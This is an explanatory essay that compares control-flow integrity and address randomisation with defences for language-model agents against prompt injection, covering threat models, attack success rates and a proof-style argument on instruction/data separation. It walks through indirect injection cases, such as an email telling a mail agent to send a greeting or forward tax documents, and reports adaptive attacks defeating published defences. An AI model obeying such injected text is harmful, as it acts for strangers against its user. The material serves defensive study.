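# Control-flow integrity and address randomisation as models for defending language-model agents against prompt injection

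## Redirected programs and redirected language-model agents

Control-flow integrity (CFI) and address randomisation (ASLR) protect compiled programs, which a processor runs directly as machine instructions. Both defend against an attacker who has found a flaw in a program and wants to use it to choose what the program does next. CFI lets a running program transfer from one piece of code to another only if a map fixed in advance includes that transfer. ASLR places the program's code and data at addresses the attacker cannot predict.

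Security researchers now borrow from these defences to protect language-model agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act, for example by reading files or sending mail. Its characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which someone places text in the model's input to make the model depart from what its operator or user asked. The borrowing is often explicit. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) cites the 2005 paper that first described CFI formally, alongside a recent defence named Prompt Control-Flow Integrity. How much of the original defences' protection carries over to agents depends on whether agents have functional equivalents of a program's memory, pointers and processor.

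### How input redirects a program

A running program keeps its instructions in code memory and the data they work on, such as a received file or the text a user typed, in data memory. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in a program counter. For most steps, the code itself determines that address. Some addresses become known only while the program runs, and the processor has to read them from a register or from data memory.

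*Control-Flow Integrity* (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016), a survey of CFI methods, identifies function pointers and return addresses as the two most important such destinations. A function pointer is the stored address of a function, and it lets a program decide at run time which function to call. A return address is the address of the instruction after a call. When one function calls another, the processor pushes this address onto the stack, a region of data memory. When the called function ends, a return instruction takes the address off the stack and execution continues there. Compilers emit calls and returns in matching pairs, but the hardware usually does not check that they match.

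A program stores the addresses that control what it runs next among its ordinary data, and in C and C++ the programmer must keep the data from overwriting them. Suppose a mail program copies a subject line into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length. A subject line that is too long overwrites whatever comes after the block, which may be a return address. If it is, then when the function returns, the processor continues at an address taken from the email.

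Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), split an attack of this kind into six steps:

1. A pointer becomes invalid, because it runs out of bounds or because the program has already released the memory behind it.
2. The program reads or writes through that pointer.
3. The read or write corrupts a code pointer, such as a return address.
4. The new value matches the address of the code that the attacker wants to run.
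5. The program follows the corrupted pointer in a call, jump or return.
6. The attacker's chosen code runs.

Address randomisation interferes at step 4, because the attacker must know the target address. CFI interferes at step 5. Neither repairs the memory error in steps 1 and 2. Burow and colleagues note that the mechanisms that would repair it had too much runtime overhead for general use when they wrote.

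Step 6 takes one of two forms, code injection or code reuse. In code injection, the attacker's input contains machine instructions and the corrupted pointer leads to them. Non-executable data, a rule that forbids the processor to run the contents of data memory as code, stops this, and practically all modern processors support it. In code reuse, the pointer leads to instructions already in the program, which may be a whole library function or a chain of "gadgets", short instruction sequences that mostly end in a return. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that a large number of such sequences can be combined to perform arbitrary computation without any function calls. Non-executable data does not prevent this, as *Return-Oriented Programming* (Buchanan, Roemer and Savage, 2008) pointed out, because every instruction in the chain is in memory marked executable.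 Szekeres and colleagues conclude that no policy can stop a code-reuse attack at step 6, since a program has to be able to run its own code. A defence against reuse must therefore act earlier, on the transfer of control.

An attacker can also change what a program does without redirecting its control flow, which Szekeres and colleagues call a data-only attack. In their example, a program stores whether the current user is an administrator in a variable called isAdmin. Overwriting that variable changes what the program permits, while every call and return still goes where it should.

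### How text redirects an agent

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. It predicts a likely next token from the tokens so far, adds it to the sequence and repeats. An application built on the model therefore has to put all the model's instructions and data into that sequence. The system prompt comes from the developer and describes the application's job in ordinary language. The user message contains the request. Retrieved text consists of passages the application fetches from a document collection, and tool results are the outputs of the agent's actions.

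A mail agent might have two tools, one that reads messages and one that sends them. Its user asks for a summary of the unread mail. In one of the unread messages, a stranger has written that any assistant reading it should send back a short greeting.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such an agent runs. The agent receives the system prompt and the user message, retrieves documents if it has a collection to draw on, and may write out its reasoning. The model then generates a tool call, a structured request for an action with a tool name and arguments. Ordinary software executes the call, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next round. In the inbox case, the first call reads the unread mail, which puts the stranger's message in the model's input a few lines after the user's request. The agent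 is doing what the user asked if it mentions the message in its summary, but if the next tool call sends a greeting, the stranger has redirected the agent without causing a memory error or making any component run differently from how its programmers intended.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a higher-stakes version of the same situation, in which the user wants a summary of unread email and one message tells the agent to forward tax documents. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives inside material the agent reads while working. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types text meant to override the developer's instructions. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 dealt with the direct form and 20 with the indirect form. They also describe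 a supply-chain form, in which the attacker's text enters through training data or the retrieval collection.

Wang and colleagues contrast agents with ordinary programs, which have separate interfaces for different inputs. An agent keeps all of its inputs in one context, with separators to label the parts. The model processes labels and contents together as one sequence, so a stranger's sentence can influence what the agent does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses in language-model applications to this shared channel for instructions and data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, adds that the exposure is inherent because reading emails and web pages is part of an agent's normal work. It concludes that the problem is architectural and that a better system prompt will not remove it.

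### What each attacker controls

A defence means little until someone says what the attacker can do. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *Control-Flow Integrity*, the paper that gave CFI its name, chose a deliberately pessimistic answer. They describe the state of a machine by its code memory $M_c$, its data memory $M_d$, its registers $R$ and its program counter $pc$. Between any two steps of the program, the attacker may make the move

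$$(M_c, M_d, R, pc) \rightarrow (M_c, M_d', R, pc)$$

where $M_d'$ is any contents whatever. The full rule also lets the attacker change most registers, apart from a few on which the checks rely. Code memory stays out of reach. *Lockdown* (2014), a later CFI system, assumes much the same attacker and adds the power to read code memory, which matters for any defence that depends on hidden addresses.

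Narisetty, Kore and colleagues describe what they call the standard model for agents in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted source, knows the system's design, including its defences, and can revise the text and try again. The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the software that enforces the security policy are off limits. The system prompt and the user's message count as trusted, although a user may paste in something a stranger wrote. Email, web pages, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents count as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues also distrust retrieved documents, whereas Wang and colleagues report that most work trusts them, and classify them as "partially trusted".

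An attacker who sends an agent one email controls less than a program's attacker, who can write to all of data memory, but the email influences the agent more directly. The model computes its next action from a single sequence that contains both the email and the user's request. In a program, a corrupted value in data memory has no effect until an instruction uses it, and the instructions are still the ones the programmer wrote. The agent's attacker also needs no bug to start the attack.

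### Why SQL injection had a cure

Databases once had a similar problem. Applications query databases in SQL, and a carelessly written application builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL. The database parses the whole string as SQL, so input that contains SQL syntax can change what the query does. Parameterised queries solved this. The application sends a query with a placeholder for the visitor's input, and the database fixes the query's structure before the input fills the placeholder. The database then treats the input as a value, whatever characters it contains.

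Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (the equivalent flaw in web pages). They list a remedy for each except prompt injection, which they mark "open". They explain that SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no grammar that marks a sentence as a command to this reader rather than a report of a command to someone else, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. To protect an inbox the way a parameterised query protects a database, the model would need a stage that fixed "summarise these messages" as the complete instruction before any message arrived, and it has no such stage. Training can make the model favour the user's request over instructions in a stranger's message, but only to a degree.

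David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers comparing the two dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent cure. He writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to describe the agent as a confused deputy, a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. The stranger, who has no right to send mail from the user's account, gets the agent to send the greeting under the user's name. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone can repair them fully.

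NIST also likens the flaw to SQL injection, but neither NIST nor Narisetty and colleagues offer a version of the parameterised query that would work inside the model. In practice, the two sides recommend similar defences. Narisetty and colleagues want a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect, and David C recommends deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do. They differ on how much protection to expect. Narisetty and colleagues read the history as showing that structural defences eventually succeeded, whereas David C advises against using a language model at all where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

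### Which parts correspond

When researchers discuss an agent's control flow, they mostly mean its sequence of actions. *From Storage to Steering* (2026), a study of attacks that work through an agent's stored memory, uses the term for the choice of tools and the order in which they run. Narisetty and colleagues list CFI among the mechanisms of CaMeL, an agent design that tracks where each value came from and checks it at the tool call. The table lists the correspondences that follow from this usage. "Close" means both parts do the same job in much the same way. "Loose" means the job is similar but a difference affects the defence. "Disputed" means there is disagreement over whether the agent has a counterpart.

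| In a program | In an agent | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which instructions run | Sequence of tool calls | Close | Software outside the model can observe and check both |
| Existing functions and gadgets | Tools the agent already has | Close | The attacker adds no new ability; the mail agent could already send |
| Data-only attack | Permitted tool calls with altered content | Close | The path stays legal while the values on it change |
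| Runtime check on a transfer | Reference monitor on tool calls | Close | Each stands between a choice and its effect |
| Control-flow graph | Policy on allowed actions | Loose | Analysis of the code yields the graph; the right actions for an agent depend on the request |
| Return address or function pointer | The model's choice of the next tool call | Loose | A pointer is one value in one place; the choice depends on the whole token sequence |
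| Unpredictable addresses | Unpredictable delimiters or wording | Loose | A jump needs an exact address; a sentence can influence a model without an exact match |
| Code memory | System prompt and user message | Disputed | Both hold instructions, but the prompt shares its channel with untrusted text |
| Code injection | Prompt injection | Disputed | Narisetty and colleagues see one family; David C sees a confused deputy |
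| Non-executable data | Training a model to ignore instructions in data | Disputed | David C regards this as an overlay on a system that draws no such line |

The close matches all concern actions, which ordinary software handles after the model has produced its output, while the disputed ones concern the token sequence itself. A variant of the inbox message falls between the two groups. In this version, instead of asking for a greeting, the stranger asks only that the message appear at the top of the summary. The agent reads the mail and writes a summary, as the user wanted, so a monitor that watches tool calls detects nothing wrong.

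### Guarantees and success rates

The CFI literature and the prompt-injection literature tend to report different kinds of result. A guarantee holds against every attacker in the threat model, however clever or patient. In CFI, Abadi and colleagues guarantee that even a powerful adversary "can never execute even one instruction outside the legal CFG" (control-flow graph). Their guarantee rests on assumptions about the machine and does not cover harm done by execution that stays inside the graph. A guarantee can also be probabilistic, as when a defence limits an attacker's chance of guessing a secret address.

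An attack success rate is the measured share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reached the goal. It covers only the attacks that the testers tried. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites a benchmark of 1,054 cases on which attacks against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, succeeded about one time in four. The review also warns that studies in this area differ in their agents, attacks and definitions of success.

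The number of attempts also matters. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since superseded, under adaptive automated attacks in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so the single-attempt figure understates the risk from someone who can send a hundred emails. Independent attempts at 4.7% each would have reached about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some cases must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, which is mildly reassuring about those cases.

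Attack success rates also depend on whether the attacker knows the defence. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. OpenAI, which trains an automated attacker against its own browser agent, says that the nature of prompt injection "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging".

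An attack success rate of zero can be weak evidence that an agent is safe. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the material an agent reads. With no defence in place, attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on tasks in the messaging app Slack and 19.0% of the time on banking tasks. No attack succeeded on office tasks, which included calendar questions, in any of three runs. The researchers suspected a fault in their set-up and examined a representative case, in which the user asked for a summary of one day's appointments and a calendar entry contained instructions for the agent. The model had received the instructions but ignored them and answered the user's question. When asked directly, it could carry out half of the attackers' goals. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the zero to a weak agent that simply answers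 the question when its task is to read and summarise, and they do not treat it as evidence that such tasks are safe.

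## What control-flow integrity guarantees and what it assumes

Before a program runs, CFI uses an analysis to determine where each transfer of control may go. During the run, a few inserted instructions before each risky transfer check the destination and stop the program if the analysis did not permit it. Abadi and colleagues showed in 2005 how to do this in software on ordinary processors, and today's compilers and chips mostly follow the same pattern. They also stated the method's assumptions, and an agent defence modelled on CFI would need an equivalent for each one.

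### Labels and checks

The control-flow graph can come from analysing source code, the compiled program or recordings of past runs, or a developer can write it by hand as a security policy. Abadi and colleagues analysed the compiled program, which let them protect Windows software without its source code.

Most transfers need no check during the run. An instruction that always jumps to the same address either agrees with the graph or does not, and a tool can settle that once, in advance. That leaves computed transfers, whose destination can vary: returns, calls through function pointers, and some jumps that compilers produce for switch statements and exceptions. For these, the method has four steps:

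1. Build the graph and sort the destinations of computed transfers into groups, so that destinations which the same instructions may reach share a group.
2. Write an identifier, a 32-bit number that serves as a label, at each destination. Every destination in a group gets the same number.
3. Before each computed transfer, insert a check that reads the number at the actual destination and compares it with the number this transfer should find.
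4. If the numbers agree, let the transfer go ahead. If they differ, abort the program.

One tool makes these changes to the machine code, and a second, simpler tool then verifies that every label and check is in place. The guarantee depends only on the verifier. If a bug in the rewriting tool leaves out a check, the verifier detects the omission before the program runs.

To avoid a race, the inserted code also copies the destination from data memory into a register, a small store inside the processor, and uses that copy for both the comparison and the jump. If the code read the pointer from data memory once for the check and again for the jump, an attacker could change it between the two reads. The label must also be harmless to execute, because the processor will try to run it as an instruction. Abadi and colleagues therefore hide the number inside a prefetch instruction, which has no effect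 on the program's results.

### Two arrays and three labels

The paper's worked example uses three labels for a function called `sort2` and the functions it calls. `sort2` sorts two arrays of numbers by calling a general routine, `sort`, once for each array. It passes `sort` a pointer to a comparison function, which is `lt` ("less than") for the first array and `gt` ("greater than") for the second. The instruction in `sort` that calls the comparison function therefore has no fixed destination.

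| Label | Where it stands | What checks for it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | At the start of `lt` and the start of `gt` | The call through the pointer inside `sort` |
| 23 | Just after that call, inside `sort` | The returns of `lt` and `gt` |
| 55 | After each of the two calls to `sort`, inside `sort2` | The return of `sort` |

The label numbers are arbitrary. The two calls from `sort2` to `sort` need no check, because their destination never changes. When `sort` compares two elements, the program checks for the label 17 at the address in the pointer. Both `lt` and `gt` start with that label, so a call to either goes ahead. The comparison function returns to the place labelled 23, and `sort` returns to a place labelled 55 when it finishes. If an attacker overwrites the pointer with the address of a system routine, the label 17 is not there, so the program stops.

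An attacker can still redirect execution along any transfer that the graph allows and the labels don't distinguish. Since `lt` and `gt` share a label, an attacker who swaps one pointer for the other passes the check, and the first array comes out in reverse order. Since both return points in `sort2` have the label 55, an attacker who alters the return address during the first call to `sort` can make it return to the point after the second call, which leaves the second array unsorted.

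### The theorem

*A Theory of Secure Control Flow* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005), a companion paper, contains the proof. It models a run of a simplified machine as a mixture of normal steps and attack steps. In a normal step, the machine executes the instruction at the program counter. In an attack step, the attacker can rewrite data memory and any of the 32 registers except the three that the checks use. Any number of attack steps can occur at any point, including between two instructions of a check. The attacker can also read all of memory. A hostile second thread inside the same program would have roughly these powers.

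The theorem covers any program that has passed the verifier and starts at its first instruction. Whatever mixture of normal and attack steps follows, each step is either an attack step, which leaves the program counter where it was, or a move to an address that the graph lists as a successor of the current one. For a run $S_0 \rightarrow S_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow S_n$, with $pc_i$ the program counter in state $S_i$, every step satisfies

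$$pc_{i+1} = pc_i \ \text{(attack step)} \quad \text{or} \quad pc_{i+1} \in \mathrm{succ}(pc_i)$$

where $\mathrm{succ}(pc_i)$ is the set of addresses that the graph allows next.

The proof is by induction over the steps of a run, and it succeeds because the attacker can influence the check only by choosing the proposed destination. The check copies that destination into the first protected register, loads the word at that address into the second, and puts the expected label into the third. It halts if the second and third registers differ, and otherwise jumps to the address in the first. The loaded word comes from code memory, the expected label is part of the check's own code, and the attacker cannot change the registers that hold the working copies. The verifier also ensures that nothing can skip the check, by ruling out labels inside the sequence and direct jumps into its middle.

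So if no path in the graph leads to a piece of code, such as a dangerous system routine, an attacker cannot run it, however badly they corrupt memory.

The theorem holds even for a graph that permits almost everything, so it does not show that the graph is a good one. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems "do not directly say that nothing bad will ever happen". The proof also assumes a small machine with ten kinds of instruction and no virtual memory, dynamic linking or threads, where a jump can never land in the middle of an instruction. Their implementation ran on x86 processors. They thought a proof for those would be feasible but laborious, and did not attempt it.

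### Three assumptions

Abadi and colleagues name three conditions that must hold, and each closes a specific way round the check.

The identifiers must be unique, meaning that their bit patterns must not occur anywhere in code memory except in the labels and the checks. If the number 17 also appeared by accident inside an unrelated instruction, the check would accept that location as a comparison function, and an attacker could send execution there. Using 32-bit numbers gives enough patterns to avoid such collisions in software of reasonable size, and an installer can pick new numbers whenever the software changes.

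Code memory must be non-writable, because an attacker who could write to it would overwrite the check. Most systems already enforced this in 2005, except while a program was loading a library or generating new code as it ran. Abadi and colleagues admit that such programs are a problem for their method, although they consider most software static enough for it to work. The Apache web server, for instance, can load many modules, but its configuration files limit the set before it starts.

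CFI requires data to be non-executable. The attacker in the model can write anything to data memory, including a copy of the label that a check expects, followed by the attacker's own instructions. If the processor could execute that data, the attacker could point a function pointer at it, the check would pass, and the jump would go ahead. The theorem fails in that case, as the companion paper states. Language models take in instructions and data as one sequence, so it is far from clear that they can satisfy this condition.

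A fourth condition is that the contents of the protected registers must not pass through data memory during a check. The program must also have no way to make data executable or code writable through the operating system. Abadi and colleagues remark that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities" and that anyone who relies on an assumption should justify or at least state it.

Abadi and colleagues also consider machines that cannot prevent data from being executed. On such a machine, the defender could draw the identifiers at random from a large set and keep them secret, so an attacker trying to forge a destination would have to guess an identifier and would probably guess wrong. They mention this variant but do not pursue it, because "a lucky, persistent, or knowledgeable attacker will still succeed". In their threat model, the attacker can read all of memory, including the identifiers, so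 keeping them secret would give no protection. They make the same objection to other defences that depend on secret values, including address randomisation.

They prefer to supply the missing condition in software rather than rely on secrets. In the companion paper's second design, every instruction that writes to memory first checks that its target lies in data memory, and every computed jump first checks that its destination lies in code memory. A second theorem gives the same guarantee on a machine that would otherwise allow data to be run or code to be overwritten. The range checks work only if CFI prevents an attacker from jumping past them, and CFI works only if the range checks keep code and data apart. One purpose of the second theorem was to show that this mutual dependence is not circular, by proving the combination as a whole.

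### Coarse and precise graphs

A graph is precise if it permits few transfers that the program would never make in normal use, and coarse if it permits many. Relying on labels alone tends to make a graph coarser. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a program with a type $T$ and a more general type $T'$, each with its own version of a method called `toString`. A call on an object of type $T$ should reach only $T$'s version, while a call on an object of type $T'$ may reach either. If each destination has only one label, both versions must share the same label so that the more general call can reach them. The call on $T$ can then also reach the version belonging to $T'$.

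A tool can restore some precision by putting several labels at one destination, or by making separate copies of a function for different callers so that each copy returns only to its own. At the other extreme, a defender can use just two labels in the whole program, one for the starts of functions and one for the points after calls. Even this rules out jumps into the middle of a function, which many exploits need. Abadi and colleagues wrote working exploits against a short function that computes a median, on a version of Windows with non-executable data switched on. The exploits first redirected a function pointer to four bytes in the middle of an existing function. That location has no label, so even the two-label scheme would have stopped them.

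Their own implementation was fairly coarse, letting a call through a pointer reach any function whose address the program used as a value somewhere. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, warn that coarse schemes often fall to more advanced attacks that stay inside the permitted set. The LLVM compiler is stricter and lets an indirect call reach only functions with the expected argument and return types. That can still leave many functions. If the intended function takes an integer and returns an untyped pointer, every other function in the graph with that signature is also a legal target. Houy and colleagues describe this over-approximation as an open research problem.

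### Returns and the shadow stack

A graph fixed in advance cannot express the rule that a function must return to the call that started it, because the correct return point changes from one call to the next. This is why `sort` could return to either point with label 55. To enforce the rule, a defence has to track which calls have not yet returned.

A shadow stack does that by keeping a second record of return addresses in memory that the attacker cannot write to. Each call adds its return address to the record, and each return either takes its destination from the record or checks the ordinary stack against it. Abadi and colleagues put theirs in a separate memory segment, a feature of x86 processors, and relied on CFI to guarantee that only the inserted call and return code touched that segment. Without CFI, an attacker might have found an instruction elsewhere in the program that changed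 it. With a shadow stack, `sort` returns to where it was called, so the attack that left the second array unsorted fails. Swapping `lt` for `gt` still works, because it involves a call rather than a return.

Once a program has protected memory of this kind, it can enforce rules about its execution history. Abadi and colleagues suggest a rule that a function $f$ may run no more often than another function $g$, and they note that such rules might prevent some confused-deputy attacks, the class in which David C places prompt injection. They did not implement these rules, and they thought the simplest form of CFI already dealt well with outside attackers who try to take over a program.

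### Costs and tests

Abadi and colleagues measured the slowdown on a Pentium 4, using eleven programs from SPEC2000, a standard set of computation-heavy benchmarks. With CFI the programs took 16% longer on average. Some barely slowed, while a chess program called crafty slowed the most, taking 45% longer. The compiled files grew by 8%. Adding the shadow stack brought the average slowdown to 21%. That figure includes CFI but not its label checks on returns, which the shadow stack makes unnecessary. Earlier software shadow stacks with comparable protection had slowed programs by 729% to 1,900%.

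To test security, they ported 18 buffer-overflow exploits to Windows from an existing suite of 20, whose creators could not supply the code for the other two. They also extended the tests to cover code reuse and attacks on pointers. None of the exploits succeeded against programs with CFI. Eighteen known exploits would be weak evidence on their own, but the theorem explains the result, since every exploit required execution to leave the control-flow graph.

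Abadi and colleagues also examined well-known attacks by hand, including the Blaster and Slammer worms, and concluded that CFI would have stopped all but Nimda and a few similar exploits. Nimda exploited software that parsed input strings, such as web addresses, incorrectly. A crafted string made the software launch the Windows command shell or another dangerous program. The software reached the instruction that launches programs by a legitimate path, so no transfer left the graph. An agent that sends a stranger's greeting through its ordinary mail tool is in a similar position because it also follows a legitimate path.

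### Deployment in compilers and processors

For almost a decade, most implementations were too slow for general use. *Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024) dates the first version in mainstream compilers, GCC and LLVM, to 2014. Windows added Control Flow Guard in 2015, and Android has used LLVM's CFI in its kernel and parts of its other software since 2018. Houy and Bartel also built a tool that detects CFI in compiled programs. It found CFI in about 29% of the binaries in Android 13, released in 2022, and in under 1% of those in Ubuntu and Debian, two common Linux distributions. The tool misses some protected programs, but too few to explain the difference. Houy and colleagues attribute part of the slow uptake to old code that breaks CFI's rules even when there is no attack, for instance because it does not follow the C standard. The check then crashes a program that used to work.

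The Linux kernel has a software check, KCFI, that closely resembles the 2005 design (Cook, 2026, *KCFI Comes to GCC*). The compiler turns each function's argument and return types into a 32-bit number and writes this label just before the function. Each indirect call carries the negative of the expected label, adds the label in front of the target, and proceeds only if the sum is zero. In Cook's example, the function's label is 5d558549 in hexadecimal and the call carries a2aa7ab7, which add up to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Otherwise, the kernel halts, or only logs a warning if its administrator has chosen that setting. Anyone can compute the labels from the source code. Cook notes that the hash used to make them does not need to be cryptographically secure, so KCFI relies on the labels being in the right places and does not need them to be secret.

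Like every scheme that groups functions by type, KCFI still lets an attacker redirect a call to another function with the same signature, as Alden (2026) notes in *Kernel control-flow-integrity support comes to GCC*. Since August 2025 LLVM has let programmers split such functions into smaller groups by hand, but the kernel was not using this when Alden wrote in February 2026. Kernel developers who build with Clang, LLVM's C compiler, have had KCFI since 2022. Alden expected GCC to gain it in version 17. When Cook posted the fourteenth version of the patches in July 2026, developers who wanted KCFI with GCC still had to apply them by hand.

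Processor makers have added their own checks. In 2005 Abadi and colleagues sketched a processor with a built-in label instruction but thought it unrealistic to expect one soon. Intel has shipped such an instruction since 2020 as part of its Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET). CET's indirect branch tracking requires every indirect call or jump to land on a label, but the labels carry no numbers, so the processor accepts any of them. This is a one-label graph in hardware, and Cook objects that it leaves every function callable. CET also includes a shadow stack that the processor maintains. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*, the processor raises a fault if a return address differs from the copy on the shadow stack.

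How much of this is available depends on the operating system. *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs*, an Intel article (Mhassni, 2026), lists the hardware support on x86, and the table also includes KCFI.

| Software | Protection for returns | Protection for indirect calls and jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | No hardware shadow stack | Indirect branch tracking; KCFI as a build option |
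| Linux programs | Hardware shadow stack | No hardware check |
| Windows kernel | Hardware shadow stack | Control Flow Guard, in software |
| Windows programs | Hardware shadow stack | Control Flow Guard, in software |

The two gaps on Linux have different prospects. In *Toolchain security features status update*, Cook, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do not expect a shadow stack inside the x86 kernel. For ordinary programs, compilers have been emitting Intel's labels for some time, but the kernel gave programs no way to switch the check on. Patel (2026) proposed a fix in *Usermode Indirect Branch Tracking*, and the revised patch of June 2026 leaves the feature off by default. For programs on RISC-V, an open processor design, Torvalds (2026) records in the kernel's history log that Linux 7.0 added CFI using RISC-V's standard extensions for both labels and shadow stacks.

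Evidence from real exploits is mixed. Mhassni reports that Intel tested a hardware shadow stack on the FreeBSD kernel, using experimental patches it had written. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a memory flaw in the kernel, and another group had used Claude Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for it, a chain of gadgets that opened a remote shell with full privileges. The exploit worked with the shadow stack off, but with it on, the kernel halted at the first corrupted return address. Intel was testing its own product against a single exploit, which it changed only to fit the patched kernel's addresses. An attacker who knew about the shadow stack would have tried another route. Mhassni also cites researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center who got around CET on Linux in 2026 by exploiting the way the system handles crashes, then helped the kernel's developers patch the weakness.

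Houy and colleagues tested LLVM's CFI on four serious vulnerabilities in real software, one from each of four common classes of memory error. They compiled each program with and without CFI and ran the public exploits against both versions. CFI blocked two of the four exploits. They chose the cases as illustrations, so this result doesn't estimate how often CFI works. They also note that CFI cannot detect data-only attacks.

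## Can a language model keep instructions and data apart?

CFI depends on non-executable data. Modern processors enforce that rule with the NX ("no execute") bit, which marks a region of memory as non-executable whatever it contains. Since 2024, researchers have built several counterparts for language models. The best of them give untrusted text a mark that its writer cannot forge or remove. However, the model's response to the mark still depends on its training, and attackers who adapt to the defence still succeed some of the time.

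### How a stranger's words reach the next action

A language model starts by looking up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. The word "send" therefore gets the same vector in the user's request as in a stranger's email.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the vector at one position with information from the positions up to it. Attention gives each of those positions a weight, multiplies its vector by the weight and by a matrix learned in training, and adds up the results. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum by the source of the text. At a position $c$ where the model is about to choose an action, the sum is

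$$\tilde h_c = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j}_{\text{trusted contribution}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j}_{\text{untrusted contribution}}$$

Here $T$ and $U$ are the trusted and untrusted positions, $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$ from the layer below, $W_V$ is the learned matrix and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight. The weights are positive and add up to one. Suppose the mail agent has read the inbox and is about to choose its next tool call, with 60% of the weight on the user's request and 40% on the stranger's message. Both contributions pass through the same matrix and are added into a single vector.

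The split also understates the stranger's influence, because it is based on position. If the user types a follow-up question after the agent has read the mail, the follow-up counts as trusted, even though its vectors have already taken in some of the stranger's message in earlier layers and pass it on.

### The inseparability argument

Pant and colleagues argue that no amount of training can make this arrangement fully safe. They first define a security property called semantic-faithful control. It allows the meaning of untrusted text, but not its encoding, to affect decisions about whether to refuse, whether to authorise a tool call, which policy to apply and whether to write to memory.

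In symbols, $s$ is the trusted text, $u$ and $u'$ are two untrusted texts with the same meaning for the task, $Y$ is the model's probability distribution over actions, and $\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}$ picks out the part of $Y$ that concerns the four kinds of decision. The property requires that

$$u \equiv_{\text{sem}} u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\, Y(s \,\|\, u) = \Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\, Y(s \,\|\, u')$$

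where $\|$ joins two texts together. If the stranger rewrites a message in another character encoding, or adds a meaningless string to it, the probability of every tool call has to stay the same.

The argument then combines three claims. One concerns provenance, the record of where text came from, and asks how well anyone could recover it from the model's internal vectors. Let $P$ be the distribution of vectors that trusted text produces and $Q$ the distribution for untrusted text. The total variation distance (TV) between them is

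$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no vector in common. When trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, even the best possible guesser, shown one vector, errs with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$. This is a standard result in statistics. A vocabulary of three tokens is enough for an example:

| Token | Share of trusted text | Share of untrusted text | Difference |
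|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "send" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "hello" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 0.6, so TV is 0.3 and the lowest possible error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.35$. A guesser achieves this error by calling "please" trusted and "hello" untrusted, and tossing a coin for "send". Perfect recovery requires a TV of 1.

Another claim, control-path exposure, is that the untrusted contribution has positive total weight at the positions where the model makes its decisions. If that weight were zero, the model could not use the email at all.

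The remaining claim, the finite-coverage lemma, is that a model's correct behaviour on the versions of a message in its training data does not determine how it behaves on other equivalent versions, unless its architecture forces it to treat them alike. People can write the same message in infinitely many equivalent ways, and training covers only finitely many of them.

Pant and colleagues conclude from these claims that no mechanism working solely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee semantic-faithful control. They exempt three kinds of system: those with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, those that block attention from one to the other, and those where a component outside the model decides on tool calls.

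### Gaps in the proof

The finite-coverage lemma shows that training does not certify the model's behaviour on unseen text. In the last step of their main proof, Pant and colleagues go from "cannot guarantee" that two equivalent texts get the same treatment to the claim that the model treats them differently, which does not follow. Testing a program on a thousand inputs doesn't certify it for all inputs, but the program may still be correct, and someone may be able to prove that by examining the code. The CFI verifier works this way, inspecting the program's instructions rather than sampling its runs. Doing the same for the weights of a large model would be very hard, but the proof does not show that it is impossible.

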